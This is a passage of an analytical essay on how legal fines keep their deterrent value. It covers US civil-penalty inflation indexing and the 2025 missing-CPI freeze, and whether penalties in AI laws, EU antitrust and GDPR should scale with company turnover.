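Indexing raises a fine automatically in line with a published statistic, usually consumer prices, so that legislators don't have to pass a new law whenever the old sum has lost its value. The simplest rule multiplies the original fine by the growth of a price index since the law passed:

fine today = original fine × (index today / index when the law passed)

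If a price index rises from 100 to 134 over ten years, an indexed maximum fine of $1 million becomes $1.34 million and keeps its purchasing power. American federal law has used two less direct methods. Under the 1996 rules, many fines kept falling behind prices. The 2015 rules worked until 2026, when one missing statistic froze civil penalties across the federal government.

### The rules of 1996

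The Federal Civil Penalties Inflation Adjustment Act of 1990 required only reports to Congress. The 1996 amendment made most agencies raise their fines, first in October of that year and then at least once every four years. Chen's article grew out of a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on how agencies work. Chen found three faults in how the increases were calculated.

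Congress limited the first inflation increase to 10%, however old the fine was. In 1958 it had set a maximum fine of $1,000 for taking a gun to an airport baggage checkpoint. Prices had risen 428% by the time of that increase, so full indexing would have raised the maximum to $5,277, but the aviation regulator could raise it only to $1,100. Later increases started from $1,100, which permanently left the maximum at about a fifth of its 1958 value. Nobody recorded the reason for the limit, but Chen suspects that opponents of automatic increases accepted them on condition that the first one was small.

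Agencies also had to use old prices. They measured inflation from June of the year in which they had last adjusted the fine to June of the year before the new adjustment. An agency that adjusted its fines in 1998 counted price rises up to June 1997. When it adjusted them again in 2000, it started counting from June 1998, so it never counted inflation in the twelve months in between. Prices rose 10.0% from 1996 to 2000, but this agency would have raised its fines by only 4.3%. One that adjusted only once, in 2000, would have raised them by 6.1%. More frequent adjustment therefore produced smaller increases, and an agency that adjusted every year would never have raised its fines, because the start and end dates would have been the same June.

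The rounding rules did the most harm to small fines. Agencies rounded each increase to a multiple that depended on the size of the fine, such as $1,000 for fines between $1,000 and $10,000. A $1,000 fine that had gone up to $1,100 under the 10% limit could not rise again until inflation justified an increase of at least $500, or 45%. The GAO calculated that this would take 15 years or more at the inflation rates of the time. The fine would then jump by $1,000, to $2,100, about twice the increase that inflation justified.

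Rounding could make the results look arbitrary. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security reviewed two immigration fines that it had last adjusted in 1999. Prices had risen 31% since then by the act's measure. The $2,200 fine rose to $3,200 because its $685 increase was rounded up to $1,000, while the $1,100 fine did not change because its $343 increase was rounded down to zero.

The Department of Agriculture had a $1,200 fine whose first increase, $120, rounded to zero. The department took the view that publishing the unchanged figure still counted as an adjustment. On that reading, the next calculation counts inflation only from the new date, so the fine cannot rise unless prices climb about 42% between adjustments.

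Some agencies missed their deadlines. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did not adjust a $5,000 fine from 1990 until 2009, by which time prices had risen nearly 80%. It then raised the fine by 10%, the most the law allowed for a first increase.

### One October against the last

In 2012 the Administrative Conference, or ACUS, asked Congress to correct all three faults, and in 2015 Congress largely did. The Federal Civil Penalties Inflation Adjustment Act Improvements Act ordered the one-off catch-up of 2016, which nearly doubled workplace safety fines, and then an increase by 15 January every year. The formula appears in agency regulations such as Counsel Stack's *20 CFR § 356.1* (2026):

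new fine = old fine × (consumer price index for the latest October / index for the October before)

The White House budget office (OMB) publishes one inflation multiplier for the whole government each year. OMB (2024) calculated the 2025 multiplier, 1.02598, by dividing the October 2024 index, 315.664, by the October 2023 index, 307.671. Agencies multiply their fines by this number and round to the nearest dollar. For example, the Interior Department office that collects oil and gas royalties raised its maximum fine for the worst violations from $76,155 to $78,134, according to the law firm Holland & Hart (2026).

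The new fine is still slightly out of date when it takes effect, since the prices behind it are from the previous October. But this lag does not build up as it did under the old rules, because each calculation starts in the same month in which the last one ended. Over two years, the formula gives

fine × (October 2023 / October 2022) × (October 2024 / October 2023) = fine × (October 2024 / October 2022)

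The October 2023 index cancels out, so the yearly steps give the same result as the simple rule that compares today's prices with those at the start, provided that every October has an index.

### The missing October

The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not passed a budget. According to *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect October prices during the shutdown. It decided not to collect them afterwards because doing so would have been expensive and possibly inaccurate, since shops and landlords would have had to remember what they charged. The bureau published no overall index for October 2025.

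The 2026 multiplier should have been the October 2025 index divided by the October 2024 index, but the January deadline passed without one. On 17 April, OMB's director cancelled the adjustment and told agencies to keep their 2025 amounts (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, M-26-11). Vought reasoned that the act names October and "does not provide for an alternative calculation", so OMB had no authority to substitute another figure. He added that firms might challenge in court any fines based on a substitute.

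The Labor Department announced in the Federal Register in May that its fines, including those for workplace safety, would not change in 2026. According to Holland & Hart, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Reserve and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did the same.

Vought's reading of the act is probably right, because Congress named a month and gave agencies no discretion over it. A company facing a fine above the 2025 maximum would have had a strong argument on appeal, although the act's stated purpose of maintaining the deterrent effect of fines might have supported a more generous reading. The loss in a single year was small. A substitute index the US Treasury calculated for its bonds implies a 2026 multiplier of about 1.0315, which would have raised the $78,134 royalty fine by about $2,460.

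### Why 2027 is probably blocked too

The 2027 multiplier should be the October 2026 index divided by the October 2025 index, but there is no October 2025 index. The bureau published the October 2026 index, which rose 0.4% on the month (Revell, 2026, *Consumer inflation rises faster than expected in October, CPI report shows*). Without the October 2025 index, the bureau has also not calculated a 12-month inflation rate for October 2026, according to The Rational Moderate's *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year* (2026).

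M-26-11 cancelled only the 2026 adjustment, but its reasoning also applies to 2027. The consultancy Mercer's *DOL, PBGC civil monetary penalties in limbo for 2026* warned that agencies might face the same problem again. As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor OMB appears to have solved it. The Labor Department has promised a "thorough review" of its penalties in 2027, following any guidance OMB issues. The Social Security Administration's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) keeps the 2025 amounts in force only until 14 January 2027, the day before the next adjustment deadline.

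If agencies skip 2027, they can next adjust their fines in 2028, by dividing the October 2027 index by the October 2026 index. That would cover twelve months of inflation and leave out the two years before, so Holland & Hart seem wrong to suggest that the formula could produce an unusually large catch-up increase when October figures become available again. Prices rose about 3.0% in the year to September 2025 and 3.7% in the year to September 2026, so fines would remain almost 7% behind prices unless Congress ordered another catch-up.

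### What a fallback looks like

The Treasury also lacked the October index, but it had a substitute within weeks. It needed the index to work out what it owed investors each day in December on its inflation-protected bonds, whose value rises with consumer prices. Under its rules, which the bond-market blog Tipswatch (2025) quotes, if the bureau has not reported an index by the end of the following month, the Treasury announces its own, based on the last available 12-month change.

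Prices rose about 3.0% in the year to September 2025, or 0.25% a month compounded. The Treasury added one month of growth at that rate to the September index to get 325.604. It will keep using that number for its payments even if a better one becomes available. The estimate may be slightly wrong, but investors knew in advance how the Treasury would make it.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also had to estimate the missing October index for its seasonal adjustments, and it used the geometric mean of the September and November indexes (the square root of their product). So there were at least two reasonable ways to estimate the October index, but the penalty statute didn't permit either of them.

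The Treasury had good reason to plan for a missing index, because investors might pay less for a bond if they did not know how the issuer would calculate its payments. Fines have no buyers to create a similar incentive, and the firms that might have to pay them gain when they stay low.

Two drafting changes would have avoided the trouble. A fallback clause could have required agencies to use the most recent index available if the October figure was missing. Congress could also have compared each October with the month in which it last set the fine, instead of with the previous October. A missing index would then delay one increase by a year, and the next increase would make up for it. Comparing with the starting month also handles falling prices better. The yearly formula only provides for increases, so if prices fell 2% and then recovered, the fine would stay the same during the fall and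 rise during the recovery, ending higher than it started even though prices had not.

### Fines written in units

Some countries set fines in penalty units. The law gives the number of units, say 10,000, and a separate law or decree sets the value of one unit. If a unit is worth $100, the fine is $1 million. Raising the unit to $103 raises this fine to $1.03 million and every other fine set in these units by 3%. A legislature can set the fines in an AI law in the same units, without writing a separate indexing clause.

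Somebody still has to update the unit. If ministers can decide whether to update it, they can freeze all fines at once by doing nothing. An automatic rule removes that choice, but it needs an index and a fallback, just as the American multiplier does. The unit must also be updated often when inflation is high. At 3% inflation, a fine that goes up once a year loses about 3% of its value before the next increase. At 60% inflation, it loses more than a third, and a firm that can postpone a fine by a few months gets a large discount.

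None of the EU, state or congressional AI clauses compared earlier uses penalty units.

### Which AI fines rise with prices

The federal scheme can index an AI fine even if the bill that creates it doesn't mention inflation. The FRONTIER Act's text, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, contains no inflation adjustment for its main fine of up to $1 million a day. But the 1990 act, as amended, applies to any civil penalty for which federal law sets an amount or a maximum, if a federal agency enforces it through an administrative proceeding or a civil action in federal court. The Attorney General could sue for the FRONTIER Act's fines, so they appear to qualify. If so, their maximums would rise every January.

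With full indexing, the maximum fine for a skipped test would still reach the break-even level after 200 days of violation ten years from now, rather than the 269 days it would take without full indexing. The general law should also raise the Schatz-Warner bill's $250,000 a day, as long as a federal agency would collect the fine through civil proceedings. The faults of the federal formula would then affect that fine too. If a shutdown again left no October index, the adjustments would omit two more years of inflation.

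The scheme doesn't cover state fines, because state law sets them. California and New York set their maximum fines in dollars, with no adjustment for inflation, and Illinois appears to do the same. The euro amounts in the EU's AI Act also appear to be fixed, although the maximums it sets as percentages of a company's sales grow with those sales.

| Fine or threshold | What happens when prices rise |
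|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, up to $1 million a day | Probably rises each year under the general federal law |
| Schatz-Warner bill, up to $250,000 a day | Probably the same, if a federal agency enforces it |
| California, New York and Illinois, up to $1 million or $3 million | Loses value until the legislature amends it |
| EU AI Act, sums of €7.5 million to €35 million | Appear to lose value until EU lawmakers amend them |
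| EU AI Act, 1% to 7% of turnover | Rises with the company's turnover |
| FRONTIER Act, revenue and spending thresholds | An official may raise them |

The last row concerns who must obey the FRONTIER Act. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill would allow an Under Secretary of Commerce to raise, but not lower, these thresholds and those for very large developers. The official would have to review them at least every two years, taking into account inflation, the cost of training models and improvements in hardware and algorithms. This is looser than indexing because the official would weigh inflation alongside other factors and could leave the thresholds unchanged.

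When a state AI law fixes its dollar amounts, inflation extends the law to smaller companies and shrinks the fine in real terms. After ten years of 3% inflation, a company would cross California's $500 million revenue threshold with sales worth $372 million in today's money. Indexing both the threshold and the fine would avoid this. A state legislature could do it with a short clause that requires an official, such as the attorney general, to publish the new amounts each January and to use the latest available index if one is missing.

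### Which index to use

Fines are usually indexed to consumer prices, which reflect what households pay for things like food and rent. This keeps a fine at the break-even level only if the firm's gain from a violation grows no faster than those prices.

Suppose consumer prices rise 3% a year, but the developer's $20 million saving from skipping a test grows by 5% a year. After ten years the saving is $32.6 million, and the break-even fine has risen from $200 million to $326 million. A $200 million fine indexed to consumer prices would have risen to $269 million, about 17% too low. It would already be too low after one year, at $206 million against the $210 million needed.

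A fine could instead be indexed to nominal GDP, the total value of what an economy produces at current prices. It grows with both prices and output. If prices rise 3% a year and output grows 2%, nominal GDP rises by about 5%, and a fine tied to it would keep up with the developer's saving in this example.

GDP is harder to write into law, however. Statisticians revise GDP estimates for years, so a statute has to specify which estimate counts, whereas the unadjusted consumer price index is normally final when published. GDP can also fall in a recession, and the legislature would have to decide whether fines should fall with it. A wage index is another option, and would track the pay of the engineers who run safety tests more closely than consumer prices do.

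None of these would help much if the gain grew as fast as a successful AI company. If the developer's saving rose by 20% a year, perhaps because a week's head start over rivals was worth more each year, it would reach $124 million after ten years. The break-even fine would then be $1.24 billion, nearly four times the GDP-indexed fine. A general index measures the whole economy, so it falls behind a firm or industry that grows much faster. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have come closer by tying fines to the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

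Indexing a fixed fine to consumer prices is still a sensible minimum, because it preserves the real value of the maximum that the legislature chose. But to keep deterring a developer whose sales double every year or two, the fine has to depend on something about that developer.

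## Should a larger firm pay a larger fine, and do turnover-based fines achieve it?

Sales are a convenient basis for fines because companies report them every year and they rise with both prices and growth. European regulators have linked fines to turnover for decades, but economic theory gives this approach limited support. In Becker's model, the fine needed to deter an offense doesn't depend on the offender's wealth, so a developer with $1 billion in annual sales and one with $200 billion should face the same fine if each saves $20 million by skipping the same test.

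### Reasons to charge a large firm more

The best reason to fine larger firms more is that the gains from many violations grow with sales. Suppose a developer breaks a rule by releasing a model too early and gains a head start worth 0.2% of its annual sales. If the chance of a fine is 10%, the break-even fine is 2% of sales for every firm, so a fine set as a percentage of sales suits this violation exactly. Such a fine works poorly for the skipped test, which costs the same whatever the firm's size.

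| Annual sales | $1 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even fine for skipping a $20 million test | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Break-even fine for a head start worth 0.2% of sales | $20 million | $400 million | $4 billion |
| A fine of 3% of sales | $30 million | $600 million | $6 billion |

The 3% fine deters the early release at all three firms. For the skipped test, it is less than a sixth of the fine needed to deter the smallest firm and thirty times the fine needed to deter the largest.

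A developer that skips a test probably gains in both ways, since it saves the cost and also releases sooner. If the fixed saving is a and the rest of the gain is a share b of sales S, the break-even fine is

F = (a + bS)/p = a/p + (b/p)S

The fine needed here is a fixed sum plus a percentage of sales, in this case $200 million plus 2%. The AI Act instead uses whichever of the two is higher, which gives a smaller fine. For a firm with $10 billion in sales, the sum and the percentage would each be $200 million, so a "whichever is higher" clause would produce only half of the $400 million needed.

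Harm can also grow with a firm's size, because a flaw in a product with 100 million users can hurt more people than the same flaw in one with 100,000. But a regulator can usually count the people affected, and turnover then adds nothing to the estimate of harm. Turnover is also a poor guide to the number of users. A free app may have millions of them and hardly any revenue, while a maker of power-station turbines has large revenues and a few dozen customers.

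Another argument for fining larger firms more is that their managers may not notice a small fine. A company with €200 billion in annual sales takes in €15 million in about 40 minutes, and a fine of that size may never reach the board. This would not matter in Becker's model, but in a real company the product manager who wants to launch early does not pay the fine, and the executives who could stop the launch tend to notice only sums that affect the company's results. Justia's *Determining the Fine* (2005) reproduces related reasons from the US sentencing guidelines for treating large organisations as more culpable, namely that taking part in a crime is more of a breach of trust when managers are professionals, and that a larger organisation is more likely to have committed crimes beyond the one before the court. The second reason is about detection, since it implies that the authorities have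 caught a smaller part of what the firm did.

There is little direct evidence on which fines boards notice, but the EU's repeat offenders provide some indirect evidence. *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* (Gentile, Reims and Petrov, 2021) describes how the European Commission doubled a fine on the chemicals group Akzo Nobel because earlier penalties, for cartels in several industries, had not changed its conduct. The glassmaker Saint-Gobain joined a car glass cartel in 1998, after Commission decisions against it in 1984 and 1988, according to the EU's submission to the OECD's *Sanctions in Antitrust Cases* (2016). Perhaps the early fines were too small for the head office to care. But a big group also has more divisions in which somebody can fix prices, so it would face more decisions than a small firm even if its managers were just as careful.

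Some people defend scaling fines to firm size as fair. Finland, for example, bases its larger speeding fines on the driver's income so that they burden rich and poor drivers equally. But a company's shareholders bear its fines, and a larger firm's shareholders may be poorer than a smaller rival's. Still, if two firms have the same profits and market value relative to their sales, a fine of 3% of sales costs somebody with €1,000 invested in either firm about the same. That may be fair, but it doesn't show that the larger firm needs a larger fine to make it comply.

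The case against scaling is that a large firm can pay a huge fine for a small breach. In 2019 Germany's federal data protection authority fined the telecoms company 1&1 €9.55 million because its call centre gave customer data to callers who supplied only a name and a date of birth. A court in Bonn cut the fine to €900,000 in November 2020. According to Orrick's *EDPB Releases New Guidelines on the Calculation of Administrative Fines* (2022), the court fiercely criticised the German authorities' model for relying heavily on worldwide turnover. The same model would have given a small firm a low fine for a serious breach.

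### Affected sales in EU antitrust law

The European Commission's method for antitrust fines avoids much of this problem by starting from the sales that the violation affected. A conglomerate that fixes the price of one minor product starts with a small fine, however large its other businesses are. The method applies the harm-based rule, using affected sales as a proxy for harm. The Commission's November 2011 factsheet, *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law*, describes affected sales over the life of an infringement as a good indicator of the damage to the economy.

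The method dates from guidelines of 2006. Under the previous guidelines, each year of a cartel added only 10% to the starting figure, so a ten-year cartel paid about twice that figure. The Commission concluded that this made fines too low for large companies in long cartels. It now multiplies by the number of years. If S is the firm's affected sales in the last full year of the infringement, r the percentage for gravity, t the duration in years and e the "entry fee", the basic amount is

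basic amount = S × (r × t + e)

The percentage r can be up to 30%. For cartels it starts at 15%, and Gentile and her co-authors found that most had received 15% to 17% by mid-2020. The highest was 25%, for makers of marine hoses who together held 90% of the market and fixed prices, quotas and tenders almost worldwide. Other antitrust violations received 2% to 11%. The entry fee, between 15% and 25% of one year's sales, is a charge for joining a cartel at all, so it has the largest proportional effect on short cartels. The Commission set the fee at the same percentage as r in all but the first three cases.

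Officials then adjust the basic amount for each firm. One earlier infringement has usually added 50%, two 60% and three 90%. The Commission can also take account of a firm's size by raising the fine if the firm has a particularly large turnover outside the affected market, as *Competition Law (Sanctions)* in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law describes. Firms have challenged these increases. The Japanese chemicals company Showa Denko persuaded a court to cut its "deterrence multiplier" from 2.5 to 1.5, then appealed to have the rest removed. The court's adviser Geelhoed (2006) gave an opinion on that appeal in *Showa Denko KK v Commission of the European Communities*. The appeal failed, and regulators still cite the case as authority for such multipliers.

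The fine cannot exceed 10% of the whole group's worldwide turnover in the year before the decision. Reductions for settling or cooperating are applied after this cap.

In this example, a firm sold €200 million of a cartelised product a year, was in the cartel for five years, and belongs to a group with €3 billion in turnover. The 10% increase for size is an assumption, and the other percentages are typical.

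| Step | Calculation | Fine so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity and duration | 16% × €200 million × 5 | €160 million |
| Entry fee | plus 16% × €200 million | €192 million |
| One earlier infringement | plus 50% | €288 million |
| Large turnover elsewhere | plus 10% | €316.8 million |
| Cap | 10% of €3 billion | €300 million |
| Settlement | minus 10% | €270 million |

Whether €270 million deters depends on what the cartel earned. The median cartel raises prices by 15% to 20%, according to OECD estimates cited in the Commission's factsheet. On €200 million of sales, that is an overcharge of €26 million to €33 million a year, or €130 million to €167 million over five years, ignoring any customers the firm lost. A €270 million fine then removes the expected gain only if the chance of detection is at least 48% to 62%. Without the earlier infringement and the increase for size, the fine after settlement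 would be €173 million, and the required chance 75% to 96%. Customers' damages claims add to the cost, but cartels are secret and many probably go undetected.

The cap weakens deterrence for firms that earn a sizeable share of their turnover from the cartelised product. In a five-year cartel at 16%, the basic amount is 96% of a year's affected sales, so the cap reduces the fine whenever the cartelised product brings in more than about a tenth of the group's turnover. If the firm in the example sold nothing else, its total turnover would be €200 million and its fine could not exceed €20 million. That is less than it gained in a single year of the cartel, so the fine could not deter it even if the Commission caught every cartel.

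Outsiders cannot easily check how the Commission chooses its percentages. Van den Bosch and Bostoen (2023), who tested all the cartel fines set under the guidelines up to 2020 for bias against foreign companies, note that others have called the process a "black box". The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complains in *Arbitrary and Abusive* that EU fines on American companies are orders of magnitude larger than those on European ones. That difference alone proves little about bias, because a method that scales with sales will produce its largest fines against the largest companies, and in technology most of those are American.

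### Twice the gain in American law

Section 3571(d) of the US federal criminal code, which applies to federal crimes in general, allows an antitrust fine to exceed the Sherman Act's $100 million limit. It sets the limit at twice the gross gain or twice the gross loss to others, whichever is greater.

A firm's size matters here only if it increases the gain or the loss. For the firm in the cartel example, twice its own gain would be €261 million to €333 million, which happens to be close to the European result. The limit can be much higher if the court counts the whole cartel's gain: €1.0 billion to €1.3 billion if the firm had a quarter of the market and its partners overcharged as much. In 2012 a jury found that makers of liquid-crystal displays had gained at least $500 million from fixing prices, and the judge fined one of them, AU Optronics of Taiwan, $500 million. The company appealed,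 arguing that only its own gain should count, and lost.

The gain is hard to prove. In *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact that raises the maximum fine, which includes the amount of the gain. The statute also tells courts not to use the rule if working out the gain would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing, and a company with good economists can make almost any calculation of gain complicated.

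When choosing a fine below the maximum, American judges consult guidelines that also use sales as a stand-in. For price-fixing, the base fine is 20% of the affected sales, so five years of sales at €200 million a year would give a base fine of €200 million. The judge multiplies this by a minimum and a maximum set by a culpability score, which depends partly on the firm's size. If senior managers took part, an organisation with at least 5,000 employees gets five points and one with 10 to 49 employees gets one. With no other factors, the multipliers are 2 to 4 for the large firm and 1.2 to 2.4 for the small one, so the large firm's fine would be €400 million to €800 million and the small firm's €240 million to €480 million. Size raises the fine by two-thirds in this example, and a firm with 500,000 employees gets no more points than one with 5,000.

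Proxies like this depend on assumptions that can be wrong. The same guidelines add points for bid rigging, but the American Antitrust Institute (2018) cited research on a large number of cartel overcharges that did not support the assumption behind the extra points.

### Turnover bands in privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 83 sets maximum fines structured like those in the AI Act, and no minimum fines. The maximum is the higher of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for lesser breaches, such as weak security, and the higher of €20 million or 4% for more serious ones, such as using personal data without a legal basis. In both cases, the percentage determines the maximum for firms with turnover above €500 million.

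These ceilings left national authorities wide discretion, and in 2019 Germany and the Netherlands each devised their own model. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) replaced such models with a common method for the EU's privacy regulators. An authority first decides which acts count as one breach and which as several. It then rates the breach's seriousness as low, medium or high and picks a starting amount of 0–10%, 10–20% or 20–100% of the legal maximum, respectively. It may reduce that amount for firms with turnover below €500 million. Finally, it adjusts for aggravating and mitigating factors, checks the fine against the maximum, and considers whether the result is "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

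The reductions for smaller firms make sense when applied to an example. If the authority starts the fine for a serious breach at half the upper-tier maximum, the starting amount is €10 million for any firm with turnover below €500 million.

| Annual turnover | Share of the starting amount that remains | Starting amount after the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | 0.2–0.4% | €20,000–€40,000 |
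| €2–10 million | 0.3–2% | €30,000–€200,000 |
| €10–50 million | 1.5–10% | €150,000–€1 million |
| €50–100 million | 8–20% | €800,000–€2 million |
| €100–250 million | 15–50% | €1.5–5 million |
| €250–500 million | 40–100% | €4–10 million |
| Above €500 million | No reduction | 2% of turnover |

At the top of every band, the result is exactly 2% of turnover. The Board has turned a fixed ceiling into something close to a percentage fine for firms of every size. In one of the Board's examples, a dating app with €500,000 in turnover sold its users' sensitive data. Without the reductions, its starting amount would be at least €4 million, or eight times its annual turnover. The Board suggests reducing this to 0.25% of that amount, or at least €10,000.

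The bands allow authorities to overcharge very large firms, which the German court disliked. In another of the Board's examples, an online store replied late to 50 of 1,000 requests from customers to see their data. The Board rates this as low in seriousness, so for firms with turnover above €500 million, the starting amount is up to 0.4% of turnover. The limit is €2 million for a shop with €450 million in turnover, but €400 million for a retailer with €100 billion, or €8 million per late reply. If that retailer saw a 10% risk of a €400 million fine, it would be worth spending up to €40 million to prevent 50 late replies. A sensible authority would start near zero instead, as the bands allow, but the percentage itself gives it no reason to.

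The Board's method considers the gain from an infringement late, as an aggravating factor. In one example, an authority raises a credit agency's fine from €100,000 to €130,000 because the agency profited by charging people for access to their own files. The Board describes the increase as counterbalancing the gain but doesn't state the gain, so the reader cannot tell whether €130,000 removes it. The Board recognises that deterrence depends on how likely a fine is as well as on its size, and it lets authorities apply a deterrence multiplier, but it offers no method for choosing one. It also stresses that its figures are starting points and that the final fine can be any amount up to the maximum, so regulators who follow the same steps can still set very different fines.

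### Whose turnover counts

A company can easily avoid a fine set as a percentage of turnover if it can choose whose turnover counts. A group with €50 billion in turnover could give its riskiest work to a subsidiary with €10 million. The upper GDPR ceiling would be €20 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counted, compared with €2 billion when the whole group's is counted.

EU antitrust law deals with this through the concept of an undertaking, the whole economic unit behind a company, which may include many legal entities. A parent belongs to the same undertaking as its subsidiary if it exercises decisive influence over it. Where the parent owns all or nearly all the shares, the authority can presume this influence unless the parent disproves it. With a smaller stake, the authority must show that the parent both could control the subsidiary and did. The GDPR's preamble refers to the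 same concept, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that the ceiling on fines depends on the worldwide turnover of the whole undertaking, according to a summary published by IEU Monitoring.

The Court went further on 13 February 2025 in a case about ILVA, a Danish furniture retailer in the Lars Larsen Group. Prosecutors accused ILVA of GDPR breaches affecting 350,000 customers between May 2018 and January 2019. Danish courts impose GDPR fines, and the prosecutors asked for 1.5 million kroner based on the group's turnover. The lower court imposed 100,000 kroner based on ILVA's own turnover, according to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*. The sum requested was only about €201,000 (converted in activeMind.legal's *Group turnover as a benchmark for GDPR fines*), so the legal maximum would not have limited the fine, and the question was mainly how to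 choose an amount below it.

The High Court of Western Denmark referred the question to the Court of Justice, which held that a fine may be calculated on the global turnover of the entire group (Pingen 2025, *ECJ*). Group turnover determines the maximum fine. When choosing the actual fine, the authority or court must also consider the undertaking to assess the real economic capacity of the company that will pay, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the "undertaking"*. The fine need not be proportional to the group's sales, so ILVA's did not have to rise fifteenfold. The group's size is one consideration, along with the gravity of the breach.

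Basing the fine on the whole group's turnover is easy to defend as a way to stop evasion. The economic case is weaker when a breach benefits only the subsidiary that committed it, because a rich parent doesn't make the gain any larger. The stronger argument is that the parent appoints the subsidiary's managers, sets their compliance budget and collects the profits, so a fine that the parent notices reaches the people who can prevent the next breach.

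### Equal sales, unequal margins

Turnover measures what customers pay a firm, and firms keep very different shares of it as profit. In *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (2013), the economists Vasiliki Bageri, Yannis Katsoulacos and Giancarlo Spagnolo argued that fines based on revenue fall hardest on firms with low margins and can push cartel prices up, and that the harm to society could be substantial.

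If a supermarket chain and a software company each have €1 billion in annual sales, a GDPR fine at the 4% ceiling costs each of them €40 million. With a 5% profit margin, the supermarket chain earns €50 million, so the fine takes 80% of its annual profit. With a 50% margin, the software company earns €500 million, so the fine takes 8%.

The effect on deterrence depends on the violation. If each firm saves €4 million by neglecting its security, the break-even fine at a 10% detection probability is €40 million for both, which the ceiling happens to match. An actual fine hurts the supermarket more, but the supermarket had no more reason to break the rule. If the violation instead wins each firm an extra €100 million in sales at its usual margin, the supermarket gains €5 million and the software company €50 million, so the break-even fines are €50 million and €500 million. The €40 million ceiling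 is then a fifth too low for the supermarket and more than 90% too low for the software company. To deter both, the ceiling would have to be 50% of turnover, ten times what the supermarket's gain requires. A percentage of turnover therefore under-deters high-margin firms, which often gain the most from extra sales.

The effect on cartel prices is less intuitive. Let a cartel sell Q units at price P, with a cost of c per unit, and let s be the share of revenue it expects to lose in fines, which is the fine's percentage times p. Its expected profit is

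(P − c)Q − sPQ = (1 − s) × [P − c/(1 − s)] × Q

The cartel therefore sets its price as if each unit cost c/(1 − s), which is more than c. If s were instead a share of the cartel's profit, expected profit would be (1 − s)(P − c)Q, and the best price would be the same as with no fine.

Suppose each unit costs the cartel €40 and it sells 100 − P units at a price of €P. Without fines, its most profitable price is €70, at which it sells 30 units for €2,100 and makes a €900 profit. At €71, its profit would fall to €899 and its revenue to €2,059. If it faces a 10% chance of losing 30% of its revenue, the lower revenue reduces its expected fine by €1.23, which is more than the €1 of lost profit. Its best price under that fine is about €70.62, so the threat of the fine slightly raises the price customers pay.

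That is a rise of less than 1%, and the effect stays small as long as detection is rare, but at a 50% chance of detection the price would be €73.53. The fine also stops some cartels from forming, which saves customers far more than 62 cents a unit. The distortion disappears if extra units cost nothing to produce, because c is then zero. The criticism of the formula is sound, but at realistic odds of detection it is a weak reason to abandon the formula, and the difference in margins matters much more.

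The usual reply is that profit is easier to hide than turnover. A group can move profit between countries by having one subsidiary pay royalties or interest to another. Consolidated accounts cancel those internal payments, but managers still decide how fast to write off equipment and how much to set aside for future losses. A firm that invests everything it earns reports no profit and would pay no fine. Under the Board's guidelines, turnover is the sales of goods and services in the company's annual accounts, less rebates and sales taxes, which leaves much less to dispute. Some room for dispute remains, because an online shop that buys and resells goods reports the full price as turnover, while a marketplace that connects the same buyers and sellers may report only its commission.

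Australian competition law uses turnover only as a fallback. For several kinds of breach, the maximum fine is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit the company and its related companies obtained, and, if the court cannot determine the benefit, 30% of adjusted turnover during the breach, according to Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth)*. If the two firms each had A$1 billion in annual sales and the same violation won them A$5 million and A$50 million, their maximum fines would be A$50 million and A$150 million. If the court could not determine the software company's gain and the breach lasted a year, its maximum would be A$300 million, so hiding the gain would double the maximum fine. Three times the benefit is still too little to deter breaches that the authorities catch less than a third of the time.

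## Is turnover the right measure for an AI developer?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, or about $185 million a day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). California's maximum fine of $1 million equals less than eight minutes of those sales, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for later violations equals 23 minutes. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for missing disclosures equals half a second of sales. The FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day would cost Anthropic 0.5% of its revenue for as long as the violation lasted.

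A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, so a $1 million fine equaled about an hour and a half of revenue. Relative to the company's revenue, the fine shrank twelvefold in one year. At 3% inflation, its real value would take 84 years to shrink that much.

That matters only if the gain from a violation has also grown, as it has for some violations. Suppose skipping a test won Anthropic one extra day of sales at its adjusted operating margin of 15%. The gain would be about $28 million, and the break-even fine at a 10% chance of detection would be $277 million. With sales from a year earlier and the same margin, the break-even fine would have been $23 million. A fine set as a percentage of turnover would have risen too, but only if the law measured turnover at the right time.

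### Last year's turnover

The AI Act applies its percentages to turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters report on its draft prospectus cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). A 3% ceiling would be about $138 million, which would not deter a developer that saves $20 million by skipping a test. Four times the latest quarter's revenue is $68 billion, and 3% of that is $2.04 billion, about 15 times as much. Anthropic took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), more than in all of 2025.

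The ceiling will jump on 1 January 2027, when it will start to be based on 2026 revenue. If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion and the 3% ceiling will be about $1.5 billion. The maximum fine the Commission could impose for the same breach would then be eleven times as high in January as in December.

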